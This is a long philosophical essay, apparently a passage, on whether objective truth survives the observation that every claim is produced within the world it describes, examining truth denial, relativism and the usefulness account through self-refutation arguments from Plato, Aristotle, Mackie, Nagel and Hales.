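# Can there be objective truth if every claim is a product of the system it describes?

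## The question and the terms it needs

A claim is objectively true if its truth does not depend on whether anyone believes it, wants it to be true or finds it useful. Most people take it for granted that such truths exist, for example that the Earth went round the Sun even when nearly everyone thought it stood still. Doubts about objective truth often begin with an observation that is hard to dispute, that every claim about the world comes from something inside the world. A human brain produces it, in a language with a history and a culture with its own concerns. Some people conclude that there is no truth, others that truth varies with one's perspective, and others that "true" only means "useful to believe". Philosophers have argued about such views since ancient Greece. Part of the difficulty is that each of these conclusions is also a claim produced by a human brain.

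Suppose someone says "truth is just a model our brains find useful", and a listener asks whether that is true. The question is fair because the speaker has made a general claim about claims. Asking whether such a claim applies to itself is called self-application. How the speaker should answer depends on what they meant, and there are at least three possibilities.

### Three claims that people run together

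Remarks like this one have defenders. In *Theories are never true, they are only more or less useful*, the philosopher of science Manuel Delaflor claims that everything readers believe is wrong, and so is everything Delaflor believes. Delaflor recommends judging theories by what people can do with them. In *Truth is the most dangerous fantasy our species ever invented*, Delaflor argues that models create reality instead of representing it. Taken at face value, these are different positions. If every belief is wrong, no belief is true. If a theory's truth could be nothing more than its usefulness, many theories are true. And if models create reality, what is true presumably depends on which model one has.

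Truth denial is the view that nothing is true, not even the sentence "snow is white". Gamester (2023), in *Nothing is true*, and Liggins (2024), in *Truth Without Truths*, defend it on the basis of paradoxes in the logic of truth, not facts about brains or cultures. Gamester's truth denier can still agree that snow is white, and rejects only the further claim that the sentence "snow is white" has a property called truth. The view also applies to itself, so if nothing is true, then "nothing is true" is not true either.

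Truth relativism is the view that claims are true only relative to a perspective, such as a person's, a culture's or a conceptual scheme's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* describes one account on which "is true" is short for "is true relative to ...", much as "it is noon" leaves out the time zone. The entry's example is "It is wrong to sell people as slaves", which a moral relativist would call true relative to a modern human rights code and false relative to the moral code of ancient Greece. Many relativists apply the view only to morality or taste. Their relativism need not apply to itself, because it is neither a moral claim nor a matter of taste. Relativism about all truth does apply to itself, so by its own account it is true only relative to some perspective.

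The usefulness account is the view that calling a claim true says only that it works well as a model or a guide to action. It has roots in the work of the American pragmatists William James and Charles Sanders Peirce, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) associates with the slogan "truth is satisfactory to believe". A recent version, in the online essay *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, equates truth with a mental map's ability to predict experience. By the account's own standard, calling it true says only that it works well.

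Nobody can consistently hold all three views. "Snow is white" is useful to believe, so it is true on the usefulness account, but a truth denier has to disagree. An objection to one view may therefore not count against the others.

### Objective truth and the truth schema

Van Inwagen (2013), in *Philosophy, politics, and objective truth*, uses the word "objective" as a reminder that the truth of a statement depends on its object, the thing it is about, and not on its subject, the person who makes it. The word does not mark a higher grade of truth. In one example, a historian explains in terms of psychology or economics why Copernicus said that the Earth goes round the Sun, and another historian replies in exasperation that what Copernicus said was objectively true. The second historian adds nothing to the astronomy, but points out that the truth of the statement depends on the Earth and the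 Sun, not on Copernicus. In van Inwagen's other example, a doctor tells a patient that there is a cancer in the patient's gut. The patient's wish that this were false may well affect what the patient believes, but not whether the cancer is there.

Van Inwagen also holds that it would be true that the Earth goes round the Sun even if no thinking creature had ever existed. This is a stronger claim than objective truth requires. Someone who thinks only sentences or beliefs can be true may say that a world without speakers and thinkers would contain no truths, although the Earth would still go round the Sun.

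The truth schema is the principle that a claim is true exactly when things are as the claim describes them. The standard example is that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. As *Tarski's theory of truth* explains, the logician Alfred Tarski required any adequate definition of truth to imply equivalences of this form. The left half of the example is about a sentence and the right half is about snow, though the repeated words can make it look empty. The difference is easier to see with a German sentence: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Neither half mentions who uttered the sentence or why.

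The schema does not, however, prove that truth is objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is neutral between realists, who believe in a world that exists independently of how people think about it, and anti-realists, who tie truth to what people can find out. For example, someone might claim that there is uranium in a region of space too distant for anyone ever to inspect. A realist will normally say that the claim is either true or false, but an anti-realist who equates truth with what people could in principle verify has no reason to say so. Both can accept that the claim is true if and only if there is uranium there. The schema does not settle their disagreement, which is about what it takes for there to be uranium there.

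Truth also differs from knowledge and certainty, though people often confuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* observes that it may be true that a flipped coin landed heads even if nobody ever looks at it. Truth depends on how things are, not on whether anyone can show how they are. Certainty is a state of a person, so someone may guess "heads" without any confidence and be right, or be certain of "tails" and be wrong.

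The third is completeness, which even people who think carefully about evidence often confuse with truth. In *Even science isn't true*, Sivers (2025) reports a scientist friend's view that science is useful but not true, because nothing in it is final or complete and every model only aims to be less wrong than the one before. Most scientists would accept that description of science, but it does not follow that science isn't true. "There is a marble in the basket" leaves out the marble's color, weight and owner, but it is still true if there is a marble in the basket. Similarly, Newton's laws of motion do not hold exactly at every speed, but it is true that they give very accurate results for a thrown ball, and physics did not have to be complete for that to be true. Calling one model "less wrong" than another also seems to require something for the models to be wrong about.

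### Two senses of "product of the system"

The discussion began with the observation that every claim is a product of the system it describes. "Product" can mean either that the system causes someone to make the claim or that it makes the claim true.

For example, light, eyes, telescopes, schoolbooks and a brain all helped produce the belief that the moon has craters, and they all belong to the same physical world as the moon. The belief is true because the moon has craters. If a different history had left everyone believing that the moon was smooth, the craters would still be there.

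A hundred-dollar bill is worth more than a ten-dollar bill, though the two pieces of paper are much alike, because people, banks and governments will give more in exchange for it. If everyone permanently stopped accepting the hundred, the claim that it is worth more would become false without any change in the paper. Here the social system does make the claim true, as well as causing people to believe it.

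Even this case gives relativism less support than one might expect. A visitor who thinks the ten is worth more is mistaken, however convinced they are, because the claim depends on what people in general accept, not on what any one of them thinks. In van Inwagen's treatment of statements about oneself, "I feel vaguely uneasy about this" is true because of the speaker's state of mind, but that state of mind is what the statement is about. Similarly, a claim about money is partly about what people believe and do.

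Every claim is very plausibly a product of the system if "product" means that the system causes people to make the claim. The conclusion that no claim is objectively true requires a stronger sense, in which the system determines whether the claim is true. This must hold for claims about the craters as well as claims about the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word in this stronger sense when it defines relativism as the view that truth and falsity are "products" of differing frameworks. Relativists have arguments for the stronger claim, for instance from disagreements that no amount of evidence seems to settle, but the fact that brains cause beliefs is not by itself such an argument.

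The two senses are easy to mix up when the topic is truth itself. In the online discussion *how large language models nuke our naive notions of truth*, one contributor argues that our notions of truth and reality must be mental creations, just like our notion of pizza. Another asks what follows from this, given that pizzas exist. The first agrees that they do, and does not deny that truth and reality exist either. Pizzas are physical objects even though our notion of them is a mental creation.

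A related worry is that every judgment of truth takes place in someone's mind, so calling a belief true might only mean comparing it with one's own. *The Useful Idea of Truth* discusses this worry and also describes two people, Sally and Fred, who both believe that a marble is in a basket. Their beliefs are in different brains but have the same truth condition, which is that the marble is in the basket. A third person who checks will form a belief of their own, and its truth will depend on the same marble. Whether anyone can check a belief without relying on other beliefs is a real problem, but it concerns knowledge rather than truth.

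### Ways a claim can undo itself

A claim can apply to itself without being defective. "This sentence has five words" is about itself, and it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the example "This sentence contains four words", which is false but not paradoxical. The Liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", does lead to a paradox, but self-reference alone cannot be the reason. Applying a theory of truth to itself may therefore give an acceptable result, and a listener who objects has to show what goes wrong.

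If something does go wrong, it is usually called self-refutation, which means that a claim fails because of what follows from it or from the act of asserting it. Castagnoli notes in *«Everything is true», «Everything is false»* that the literature has no agreed definition of the term, and writers have applied it to failures with quite different consequences. The philosopher J. L. Mackie drew some of the important distinctions, and *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth* (Brandon, 1982) explains them with everyday examples.

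Some claims contradict themselves, such as "John knows that John knows nothing". People can know only what is true, so if John knows this, he knows nothing. But he would then know at least one thing. The claim is therefore false, whoever makes it and however they put it. "John knows nothing" does not contradict itself and might well be true, but John cannot know it. Castagnoli would call claims like the first self-contradictions and keep the word "self-refutation" for other cases.

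With other claims, the problem is the act of asserting them. A person who shouts "I'm not shouting" is wrong, but could have whispered the same words and been right. Changing the manner of assertion doesn't always help. To assert something seriously is to present oneself as believing it, so no one can coherently assert "I believe nothing", even in a whisper or in writing. But what the speaker is trying to say may still be true. Brandon's example is Descartes, who could never coherently have asserted that he was not thinking, although today it is true that Descartes is not thinking. An argument of this kind shows that a certain speaker cannot coherently assert a claim, but a further argument is needed to show that the claim is false.

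A claim can also remove the reasons for believing it. Woods, in *The Self-Effacement Gambit*, calls an argument self-effacing when accepting its conclusion would undermine the support for one of its premises. One of his examples concerns the rule in ordinary logic that if A proves B and B proves C, then A proves C. Some logicians propose a weaker logic without this rule, and part of their case is that ordinary mathematics would survive the change. But the available demonstration of this relies on the rule, so anyone who adopts the weaker logic because of the demonstration loses that reason for accepting it. The weaker logic may still be the right one, and someone may find a demonstration that avoids the rule.

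Critics of relativism do not always say which of these failures they mean. *Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* (2006) quotes the philosopher Harvey Siegel's charge that "defending the doctrine requires one to give it up". Read literally, his charge is about the act of defending relativism and the reasons a relativist can offer. Relativism could be indefensible in that sense without being false.

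Truth denial, truth relativism and the usefulness account are all subject to self-application, as is the opposing view that claims made inside a system can be objectively true of it. Some people question truth without asserting any thesis about it, and it is less clear what could be applied to itself in their case. Three questions divide these positions: whether a language can state its own truth, how much an embedded observer (one that is physically part of what it observes) can know about the whole, and whether learning how a belief was produced undermines it.

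## The view that "nothing is true" refutes itself

The view that nothing is true can seem easy to refute, because anyone who asserts it seems to be saying that this claim, at least, is true. Castagnoli observes that modern philosophers have mostly found the view too absurd to spend much time on. But ancient philosophers argued against it repeatedly and could name people who held it, such as Xeniades of Corinth, who reportedly taught that everything is false.

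### The ancient arguments

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle describes people who think that every statement might be false in the way that "the diagonal of a square is commensurate with the side" is false. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both lines. His main reply relies on what "true" and "false" mean, rather than on applying "everything is false" to itself. If one person affirms that snow is white and another denies it, one of them must be right, because a denial is false only when the matching affirmation is true. "Snow is white" and "snow is not white" therefore cannot both be false, so not every statement is false.

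Aristotle then adds what he calls a familiar objection, that such views destroy themselves. Anyone who says that everything is false counts their own statement among the false ones. Castagnoli points out that Aristotle stops there and does not conclude that "everything is false" is false. Castagnoli thinks the argument is meant to defeat an opponent in debate, who has to admit to having said something false. He reads Plato's argument against Protagoras as having a similar purpose.

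*Uma solução aristotélica para o paradoxo do mentiroso em Metafísica IV, 8* (de Almeida, 2013) offers a rival interpretation, in which Aristotle holds that every statement also asserts its own truth. Someone who states that everything is false would then be asserting that this very statement is both true and false, which is impossible, so the statement is necessarily false. The disagreement matters because a person can lose a debate while defending a correct claim. De Almeida's principle would make Aristotle's argument a proof that the claim is false, not just a way to win the debate. But the principle is contentious, since "snow is white" appears to be about snow and not about any statement.

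Augustine gives a more ambitious argument in *Two Books of Soliloquies*, a dialogue between himself and his own Reason. If truth perished, it would be true that truth had perished. But nothing can be true if there is no truth, so there would still be truth. Therefore truth cannot perish. The argument doesn't depend on anyone asserting anything or conceding anything to an opponent. Castagnoli finds no clear earlier self-refutation argument that aims to establish how things must be, and not only what a speaker must admit.

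The step from "truth has perished" to "it is true that truth has perished" is questionable. If only sentences can be true, and all sentences perished along with everything else, no sentence would be left to be true. In 1964 the philosopher J. L. Mackie published two short proofs about "nothing is true", one of which depends on the same kind of step.

### Mackie's two proofs

Let *p* stand for any claim, such as that snow is white, and let T*p* stand for "it is true that *p*". Mackie's proofs use two rules about truth, which logicians often call T-Out and T-In.

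- T-Out: if T*p*, then *p*. If it is true that snow is white, then snow is white.
- T-In: if *p*, then T*p*. If snow is white, then it is true that snow is white.

Together the rules amount to the truth schema. Brandon explains that other expressions don't obey both rules. "John knows that" obeys the first but not the second, because grass can be green without John knowing it. "John believes that" obeys neither.

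Now let N be the claim that nothing is true. Mackie's first proof uses T-Out.

1. For every claim *p*, if T*p*, then *p*. (This is T-Out.)
2. If TN, then N. (This applies line 1 to N.)
3. If TN, then not-N. (If N is true, then something is true, namely N.)
4. Therefore, not-TN. (By lines 2 and 3, TN would lead to both N and not-N, which is a contradiction.)

It is not true that nothing is true, but a truth denier can accept this without giving up the view, because the view applies to itself. Similarly, John may know nothing, even though he cannot know that he knows nothing.

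The second proof uses T-In and reaches a stronger conclusion.

1. For every claim *p*, if *p*, then T*p*. (This is T-In.)
2. If N, then TN. (This applies line 1 to N.)
3. If TN, then not-N. (The reason is the same as before.)
4. If N, then not-N. (This follows from lines 2 and 3.)
5. Therefore, not-N.

This time the conclusion is that N itself is wrong, so something is true. A truth denier cannot accept this and has to find a mistake in the proof.

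A truth denier will probably do better to question T-In than the last step, from line 4 to line 5. That step concludes that N is false because N implies its own negation. Either N holds or it does not, and if it holds, then it does not, so in both cases it does not hold. Even intuitionistic logic, which rejects the rule that every claim either holds or does not, accepts this step. Castagnoli collects evidence that Aristotle and the Stoic logician Chrysippus would have objected, because they thought that no claim could imply its own negation. On their view, line 4 could never be correct. Several modern historians of logic think Aristotle was wrong about this.

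Anyone who accepts T-In and also accepts that snow is white can conclude that "snow is white" is true, and hence that something is true, without applying "nothing is true" to itself. Mackie's proof has the advantage of needing no premise about snow or anything else in the world, so it also works against someone who refuses to accept that snow is white.

### What the second proof assumes

Castagnoli objects that the second proof begs the question. According to T-In, whenever something is so, there is a corresponding truth. Anyone who thinks that nothing is true but that some things are so already rejects this. A self-refutation argument should rely only on the claim under attack and whatever its defender must accept by holding it. T-In is neither, so even if the proof works, it does not show that "nothing is true" refutes itself, because it relies on a separate assumption about truth.

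He also finds an ambiguity in Mackie's symbol T. "It is true that snow is white" can mean just that snow is white, or it can mean that a certain sentence or proposition, "snow is white", has the property of being true. On the first reading, T-In is trivial and the second proof shows that something is the case, which a truth denier like Gamester can accept, since he agrees that snow is white. On the second reading, the conclusion does contradict truth denial, but T-In is then a substantial assumption that the denier rejects.

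The medieval philosopher John Buridan gives a case where T-In seems to fail. For Buridan, a proposition was a particular spoken or written sentence that someone asserts. Suppose God annihilated all the true ones. No proposition would be true, so things would be as "no proposition is true" describes them. But nobody could truly say so, because saying it would produce a proposition. As Castagnoli puts it, it may be possible that nothing is true even though "nothing is true" could not be true. Line 2 of the second proof, which goes from N to TN, does not allow for this.

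One can avoid the problem by taking propositions to be abstract objects that exist whether or not anyone expresses them. If God silenced every speaker, the proposition that snow is white would still be true or false. But perhaps abstract objects did not have to exist either. *What does nihilism tell us about modal logic?* discusses an argument by Brauer, who holds that there could have been absolutely nothing, not even propositions. The paper restates the argument in terms of truth *at* a world, where people in the actual world use their own sentences to describe a possible world that contains no sentences. "There are no propositions" may correctly describe such a world without existing in it, much as someone in the corridor can correctly say "there is nobody in the room."

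Buridan's case threatens the claim that there had to be truths, but not the weaker claim that there are some, since the actual world contains plenty of sentences. Mackie described "there are some truths" as necessarily true, but he may have meant only that the logic of the word "true" guarantees it. According to *Mackie and Boyle on Self-Refutation* (Coady, 2025), Mackie held that self-refutation arguments do not establish metaphysically necessary conclusions, that is, conclusions about how reality must be. If so, Buridan's case is an objection to Augustine more than to Mackie, because Augustine was trying to prove that truth would survive the end of everything else.

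### Whether the denier is still talking about truth

A truth denier who rejects T-In has to say that snow is white but that the sentence "snow is white" is not true. On the ordinary understanding of "true", however, snow being white is all it takes for the sentence to be true. Someone who says that there are no bachelors, and then explains that they do not count unmarried men as bachelors, is using the word "bachelor" for something else and has not discovered anything about unmarried men. A truth denier may be doing the same with "true".

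Castagnoli takes this reply seriously. A critic who insists on T-In risks begging the question, but a denier who rejects everything people ordinarily accept about truth risks changing the subject, and it is often hard to say which of them is at fault. Aristotle seems to have had a similar difficulty in mind. He recommends first asking opponents to agree that words have a meaning, and then arguing from what "true" and "false" mean, rather than starting by asking them to agree that something is or is not so. An opponent can still refuse to accept the definitions, but must then explain what the dispute is about.

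Gamester has an answer to the charge of changing the subject. He starts from the ordinary idea that truth, if there is such a property, obeys both T-In and T-Out for every claim. He then argues that no property can do this, because the Liar sentence would lead to a contradiction, so no property is truth and nothing is true. Someone who denies that there are witches can agree with everyone else about what a witch would be, and Gamester can likewise agree with his critics about what truth would be. *Revenge for Alethic Nihilism* (Armour-Garb and Woodbridge 2023) explains that he even lets people go on calling sentences true as a kind of pretense, because the word is useful for such things as endorsing everything a witness said without repeating it. The paper describes Liggins's earlier version of truth denial as less permissive.

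Gamester is therefore still talking about truth, and the disagreement is about whether truth has to obey T-In without exception. His critics can reply that T-In fails, or needs restating, only for troublesome sentences such as the Liar. It would still hold for "snow is white", and one ordinary truth is enough to refute the view that nothing is true. This reply seems more natural, because when a rule works in countless ordinary cases but fails in a few strange ones, people usually restrict it rather than conclude that it never applied to anything. But it is hard to say exactly which sentences to exclude, and Liggins argues that doing without truths solves a wide range of paradoxes more simply.

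Most people who say that there is no truth say so on the grounds that human brains produce every claim, not for Gamester's reasons. Those grounds give no reason to doubt T-In. Someone who denies truth because of them, but still thinks that snow is white, has not explained why the step from "snow is white" to "'snow is white' is true" should fail.

### Nagel's argument about reason

In *The Last Word* (1997), the philosopher Thomas Nagel makes a more general argument that does not depend on T-In. He argues against the view that reasoning, including logic and arithmetic, only expresses the outlook of a person, a culture or a species. People who defend this view have to give reasons for it. They might say that cultures disagree, or that evolution shaped human brains for survival and not for finding truth. They expect even people with a different outlook to see that these facts support the view.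 But if the view is right, no reason has that kind of authority, so its defenders rely on something they reject.

Nagel's example is the claim that everything is subjective. If the claim is meant to be objectively correct, it is a counterexample to itself. If it is meant to be only subjective, it does not rule out anything that other people regard as objective, including their view that it is objectively false. Nagel accepts that any particular piece of reasoning can be wrong and that an outside explanation can reveal a bias, but he argues that people find such mistakes by more reasoning. A psychologist can explain why people believe that two and two make four, but no one can treat all of arithmetic as a mere fact about psychology while relying on arithmetic and logic to assess the explanation.

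This objection is hard to answer for someone who claims to have good reasons for thinking that there are no good reasons. It is less effective against a critic who only borrows an opponent's principles. Such a critic can say, "By your own standards, your standards lead to a contradiction", without accepting those standards. Nagel could reply that a contradiction counts against the principles that lead to it only if some standards of reasoning are correct, but the critic can leave that problem to the opponent as well. The critic then no longer has an argument that reason is subjective, only a difficulty for people who believe it is objective, which was enough for some ancient sceptics.

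Reason may also be unreliable even if people cannot avoid relying on it. A traveler with only one map has to rely on it, but the map may still be wrong. Nagel's best answer is that the traveler could check the map by looking at the roads, whereas nobody can check all reasoning at once without using some of it. Nobody could therefore act on the doubt about reason or find evidence for it, though this does not quite prove that the doubt is mistaken.

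Truth denial is a further test, because Gamester defends it with careful arguments that he presumably thinks are good. Nagel's argument shows that Gamester must accept some standards of good reasoning, but it does not immediately follow that he must accept that something is true. Logicians usually define a valid argument as one that cannot have true premises and a false conclusion. If nothing could be true, every argument would be valid by that definition, including terrible ones. A truth denier therefore needs a different explanation of what makes an argument good, for example that if things are as the premises describe them, they must be as the conclusion describes them. Needing one is a disadvantage of the view, but it does not make the view contradictory.

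### Making an exception of one's own claim

Another way out is to say "Nothing is true except this claim". According to Castagnoli, the earliest surviving discussion of this move is in Aristotle, who replies that one exception leads to infinitely many. If the claim is true, then it is also true that the claim is true, and true that this is true, and so on without end.

The speaker can widen the exception to cover the whole series, claiming that nothing is true except this claim, the claim that it is true, the claim that *that* is true, and so on. This could be correct in a world where nobody had ever said anything else, but the actual world also contains sentences about snow. By T-In, "snow is white" is true if snow is white, and "snow is not white" is true if it isn't. Either way there is a truth outside the series, so the claim is false. The speaker can avoid this only by holding that T-In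 fails for claims about snow.

Someone who says "nothing is true" can consistently exempt that claim, but then needs a reason to treat it differently, and the usual reasons for denying truth do not provide one. Suppose the reason is that human brains produce all claims. A human brain also produced the exempted claim. The same problem arises if the reason is that language distorts everything people say, or that every claim serves someone's interests. If such a feature prevents all other claims from being true, it should prevent this one too. If it does not, it may not prevent the others either.

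Some exceptions are easy to justify. "No claim in astrology is true" is not a claim in astrology, so it does not apply to itself. One can have good grounds for it, such as the failure of astrologers' predictions, but it does not affect the truth of claims outside astrology. Someone who says "Nothing is true except this" rejects almost every other claim, and has to explain why this one alone is exempt. In both cases the speaker has stopped denying truth outright, because the speaker claims that at least one statement is true.

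### How much one truth shows

Given T-In, if even one claim holds, at least one thing is true. This refutes outright truth denial, but it is a very weak conclusion. Castagnoli compares it to a sheet of paper with the words "All writing has been cancelled from this sheet". That sentence cannot be true, because it is itself writing on the sheet, but it does not follow that the sheet has any other writing on it.

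Augustine draws a much stronger conclusion in the *Soliloquies*. He argues that truth can never perish and that it dwells in human souls, so souls must be immortal. Even if his argument about truth works, it guarantees only the truth that everything else has perished, and Castagnoli notes that this might include souls. If they had perished, that truth would have to exist without anyone to believe it, which is the opposite of what Augustine hoped to show.

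Brandon finds a similar overreach in an argument by the legal philosopher John Finnis, who tried to show that nobody can coherently deny that truth is worth pursuing. Someone who makes a serious assertion presumably cares whether that particular claim is true, but it does not follow that they care about the truth of every claim. Finnis's phrase "truth is worth pursuing" is ambiguous between *some* truths and *all* truths, and "there is truth" can be ambiguous in the same way. Mackie's second proof shows that at least one claim is true, but any particular claim about history, morality or the stars could still be false.

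Applying T-In again to Mackie's conclusion does yield one specific truth, that something is true. One can then add that it is true that something is true, and so on forever, without learning anything about snow. Someone who follows the proof may know that something is true without knowing whether any particular claim about the world is true. The proof also does not settle how many truths there are apart from these repetitions. Nor does it show that any of them is objective, because T-In applies to claims about the value of money, which depends on what people accept, as much as to claims about the moon. A relativist can accept all of this and add that "something is true" is, like every other truth, true only relative to a perspective.

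## The view that truth is relative, applied to itself

The best-known ancient relativist about all truth is Protagoras, a Greek thinker of the fifth century BC, whose lost book *Truth* reportedly opened with the claim that man is the measure of all things. Much of what philosophers say about him relies on Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*. In Plato's example, the same wind feels cold to one person but not to another. According to Protagoras, the wind is cold for the first person and not for the second, and there is no further fact about whether it is simply cold.

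Plato's Protagoras extends this to beliefs of every kind. Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, formulates the doctrine as the principle that a claim is true for a person if and only if that person believes it. Later relativists usually make truth relative to something larger than a person. *Neo-Meilandian Truth-Relativism of a Weak Sort* lists their proposals, which include world views, paradigms, forms of life and conceptual schemes. "Perspective" can stand for any of these, because the objections take much the same form whichever one a relativist chooses.

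The view is most attractive in disputes where nobody seems to have made a mistake. Hales, in *A Companion to Relativism* (2011), gives the example of two people who disagree about whether spicy lamb curry is delicious. They could argue forever, and it would be odd to say that one of them has the facts wrong. A relativist can say that both are right, each from their own perspective. Relativism about all truth treats every claim this way, including claims about the moon's craters and relativism itself.

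### Plato's argument against Protagoras

In the *Theaetetus* (170e to 171c), Socrates begins by supposing that nobody believes Protagoras's doctrine, not even Protagoras. It would then be true for nobody. But Protagoras did believe it and most people do not, so Socrates adds that it is more false than true, in proportion to how far they outnumber him. Most scholars think little of this head count. Socrates then gives an argument that he calls "most exquisite":

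1. Protagoras holds that whatever a person believes is true for that person.
2. Other people believe that this doctrine is false.
3. So Protagoras must admit that their belief is true.
4. If their belief is true, the doctrine is false. So Protagoras must admit that it is false.
5. The other people do not admit that they are wrong, and Protagoras must agree that they are right about this too.
6. So everyone disputes the doctrine, including Protagoras.
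7. So it is not true for anyone, not even for him.

The mistake seems to be in step 3. Steps 1 and 2 imply only that the other people's belief is true *for them*. Step 4 should therefore be that the doctrine is false for them, which Protagoras can admit while it remains true for him. Plato drops the qualification where the argument would fail with it, then brings it back in the last step.

The classicist Gregory Vlastos thought Plato was just careless. Myles Burnyeat, whose 1976 article started much of the modern debate, found this hard to believe. Plato states the doctrine with the qualification shortly before the argument. He also has Theodorus, a mathematician and friend of Protagoras, answer Socrates's questions, so that the doctrine gets a fair hearing. Gail Fine's explanation is that Plato's Protagoras is not a relativist and thinks every belief is true without qualification. The argument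 would then be valid, since anyone who thinks all beliefs are true must also accept as true the belief that some are not. But Erginel objects that Plato would then win very easily, against a view that differs from the one he has just described.

Burnyeat puts the missing words back and argues that Protagoras still loses. He interprets the doctrine as saying that each person lives in a private world, where things are as that person believes them to be. Socrates believes that the doctrine is false, so it is false in Socrates's world. Burnyeat infers that the doctrine does not hold of Socrates's beliefs, so Socrates does not live in such a world. But the doctrine was supposed to hold of everyone, so Protagoras has conceded an exception.

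Fine and Michael Wedin reply that what is true *in* someone's world need not be true *of* it. In the world of a detective novel, it is true that the detective is a real person whom nobody invented, but it does not follow that nobody invented the detective. Similarly, it could be true in Socrates's world that there are no private worlds, even though Socrates lives in one. This seems to me a good reply, and Burnyeat's version needs a further reason to move from "in" to "of".

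Protagoras might say that the doctrine that truth is relative is itself absolutely true, and that only other claims are relative. *Global Relativism and the Problem of Self-Refutation* (Radovanović, 2025) recommends a similar relativism, which makes a higher-level claim about ordinary claims and does not apply to itself. Erginel points out that this exempts far more than one claim. If the doctrine is absolutely true, so are its instances, such as "'the wind is cold' is true for Socrates if and only if he believes it", and there is an instance for every person and every claim.

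Erginel sees a worse problem if the doctrine is both absolutely true and false for Socrates. The two kinds of truth would then have little to do with each other. Even a firm believer in objective truth could accept that the doctrine is "false for Socrates", if this only means that Socrates rejects it. Protagoras would do better to treat his doctrine like every other claim, as true for some people and not for others, if he can do so without contradiction.

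### Hales's logic of perspectives

In 1997 Steven Hales tried to settle this with a logic of perspectives, modelled on the logic of possibility and necessity. Logicians often explain "possibly" as "in some possible world" and "necessarily" as "in every possible world". Hales calls a claim relatively true if it is true in some perspective, and absolutely true if true in every perspective. "Everything is relative" then means that every claim is true in some perspective and untrue in another. Absolutism, its negation, is the view that at least one claim has the same truth value in every perspective.

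As Kölbel (1999), in *Saving Relativism from Its Saviour*, reports, Hales argues that "everything is relative" fails whichever kind of truth it has.

- Suppose it is true in all perspectives. Then at least one claim has the same truth value everywhere, namely this one, so not everything is relative.
- Suppose it is true in some perspectives but not in others. Then absolutism is true in some perspective. In that perspective, some claim is true in all perspectives. Hales assumes that whatever is absolutely true according to one perspective is absolutely true. So some claim is absolutely true, and again not everything is relative.

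Hales proposes a weaker principle instead, that whatever is true is true relative to some perspective. This resembles the principle that whatever is true is possible. Hales's principle can apply to itself without contradiction. If it is true, it must be true in at least one perspective, and it can be true in all of them because it does not imply that any claim is untrue in any perspective. *Relativism and the Foundations of Philosophy*, a review of Hales's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds that the principle is compatible with every truth being absolute.

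Kölbel thinks this makes it too weak to count as "relativism", since even the strictest absolutist could accept it. Hales acknowledges this and says relativists must also argue that most truths are *merely* relative, meaning true in some perspectives and untrue in others. That is a substantive claim, but it is weaker than the claim that everything is relative. Whether relativists had to give up the stronger claim depends on the assumption in Hales's second case.

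### A model with two perspectives

The assumption is that whatever is absolutely true according to one perspective is absolutely true. A small model shows how this can fail. In Hales's logic, a perspective may be unable to take account of some others. Those it can take account of are visible from it. "In all perspectives", said from a perspective A, means in all perspectives visible from A. Suppose there are two perspectives, A and B. Both are visible from A, but only B is visible from B. A claim *p* holds at B but not at A.

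| Perspective | Visible from it | Does *p* hold there? | Does "*p* holds in all perspectives" hold there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and B | No | No |
| B | B | Yes | Yes |

The only perspective visible from B is B itself, and *p* holds there, so at B *p* holds in all visible perspectives. B is visible from A, so at A it is true in some perspective that *p* holds in all perspectives. But A is also visible from itself, and *p* fails there, so *p* does not hold in all the perspectives visible from A. Hales's assumption is therefore false in this model.

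If A were also visible from B, "*p* holds in all perspectives" would be false at B and the counterexample would disappear. So the refutation works only if visibility is mutual, but that is not enough. Suppose three perspectives, X, Y and Z, are in a row, each visible from itself and its immediate neighbors, and *p* holds at X and Y but not at Z. Then "*p* holds in all perspectives" is true at X, because only X and Y are visible from there. Since X is visible from Y, it is true at Y that in some perspective *p* holds in all perspectives. But Z is also visible from Y, so "*p* holds in all perspectives" is false at Y. To rule this out, Z must also be visible from X whenever Y is visible from X and Z is visible from Y. Kölbel notes that Hales's assumption follows once visibility has both features.

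A relativist has little reason to grant them both. B resembles the perspective of an absolutist, who recognizes only one perspective. Whatever holds at B holds in every perspective visible from B, so absolutism is true there. A relativist at A can admit this without accepting that absolutism is true at A. Kölbel quotes Hales's remark that "there is no deep fact about commensurability" (Hales's term for visibility). Hales had also hoped that his logic would be neutral between relativists and absolutists, but it cannot be neutral if it includes an assumption that makes one side wrong from the start.

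Kölbel finds a similar mistake in Hales's informal argument. Hales starts from the premise that relativism is true in some perspectives and concludes that the truth value of every claim varies across perspectives. But the premise implies only that this conclusion is true in those perspectives.

But the model does not show that everything could be relative. "*p* holds in some perspective" is true at both A and B, so from A it counts as absolutely true. One could make this claim relative by adding a third perspective, visible from A, from which *p* holds nowhere. But no added perspective will make "*p* and not-*p*" true anywhere unless it contradicts itself, and Kölbel doubts that anyone would be interested in such perspectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in later work he excludes claims such as "an object is identical to itself" from relativism. A sensible relativist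 will probably follow him and say that every claim is relative except those that logic settles.

### Describing perspectives from outside

The model describes A and B as if from outside, and specifies without qualification which perspectives are visible from where. Erginel raises a similar problem for relativists who treat their doctrine like every other claim. These relativists present relativism and its denial as equally true, each in the private worlds of the people who believe it. That picture includes private worlds, which an opponent like Socrates says do not exist. The relativists have therefore assumed that relativism is right in order to describe a situation in which neither side is more right than the other. Erginel concludes that relativism cannot be a merely relative truth, and that Plato's argument succeeds after all.

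The philosopher Thomas Bennigson tried to describe the dispute more fairly by giving each side its own view of the other. On his account, a certain sentence is true in the relativist's framework and false in the absolutist's when judged from the relativist's framework, but false in both when judged from the absolutist's. Erginel would object that this is still a relativist's description, since each framework still has its own truths.

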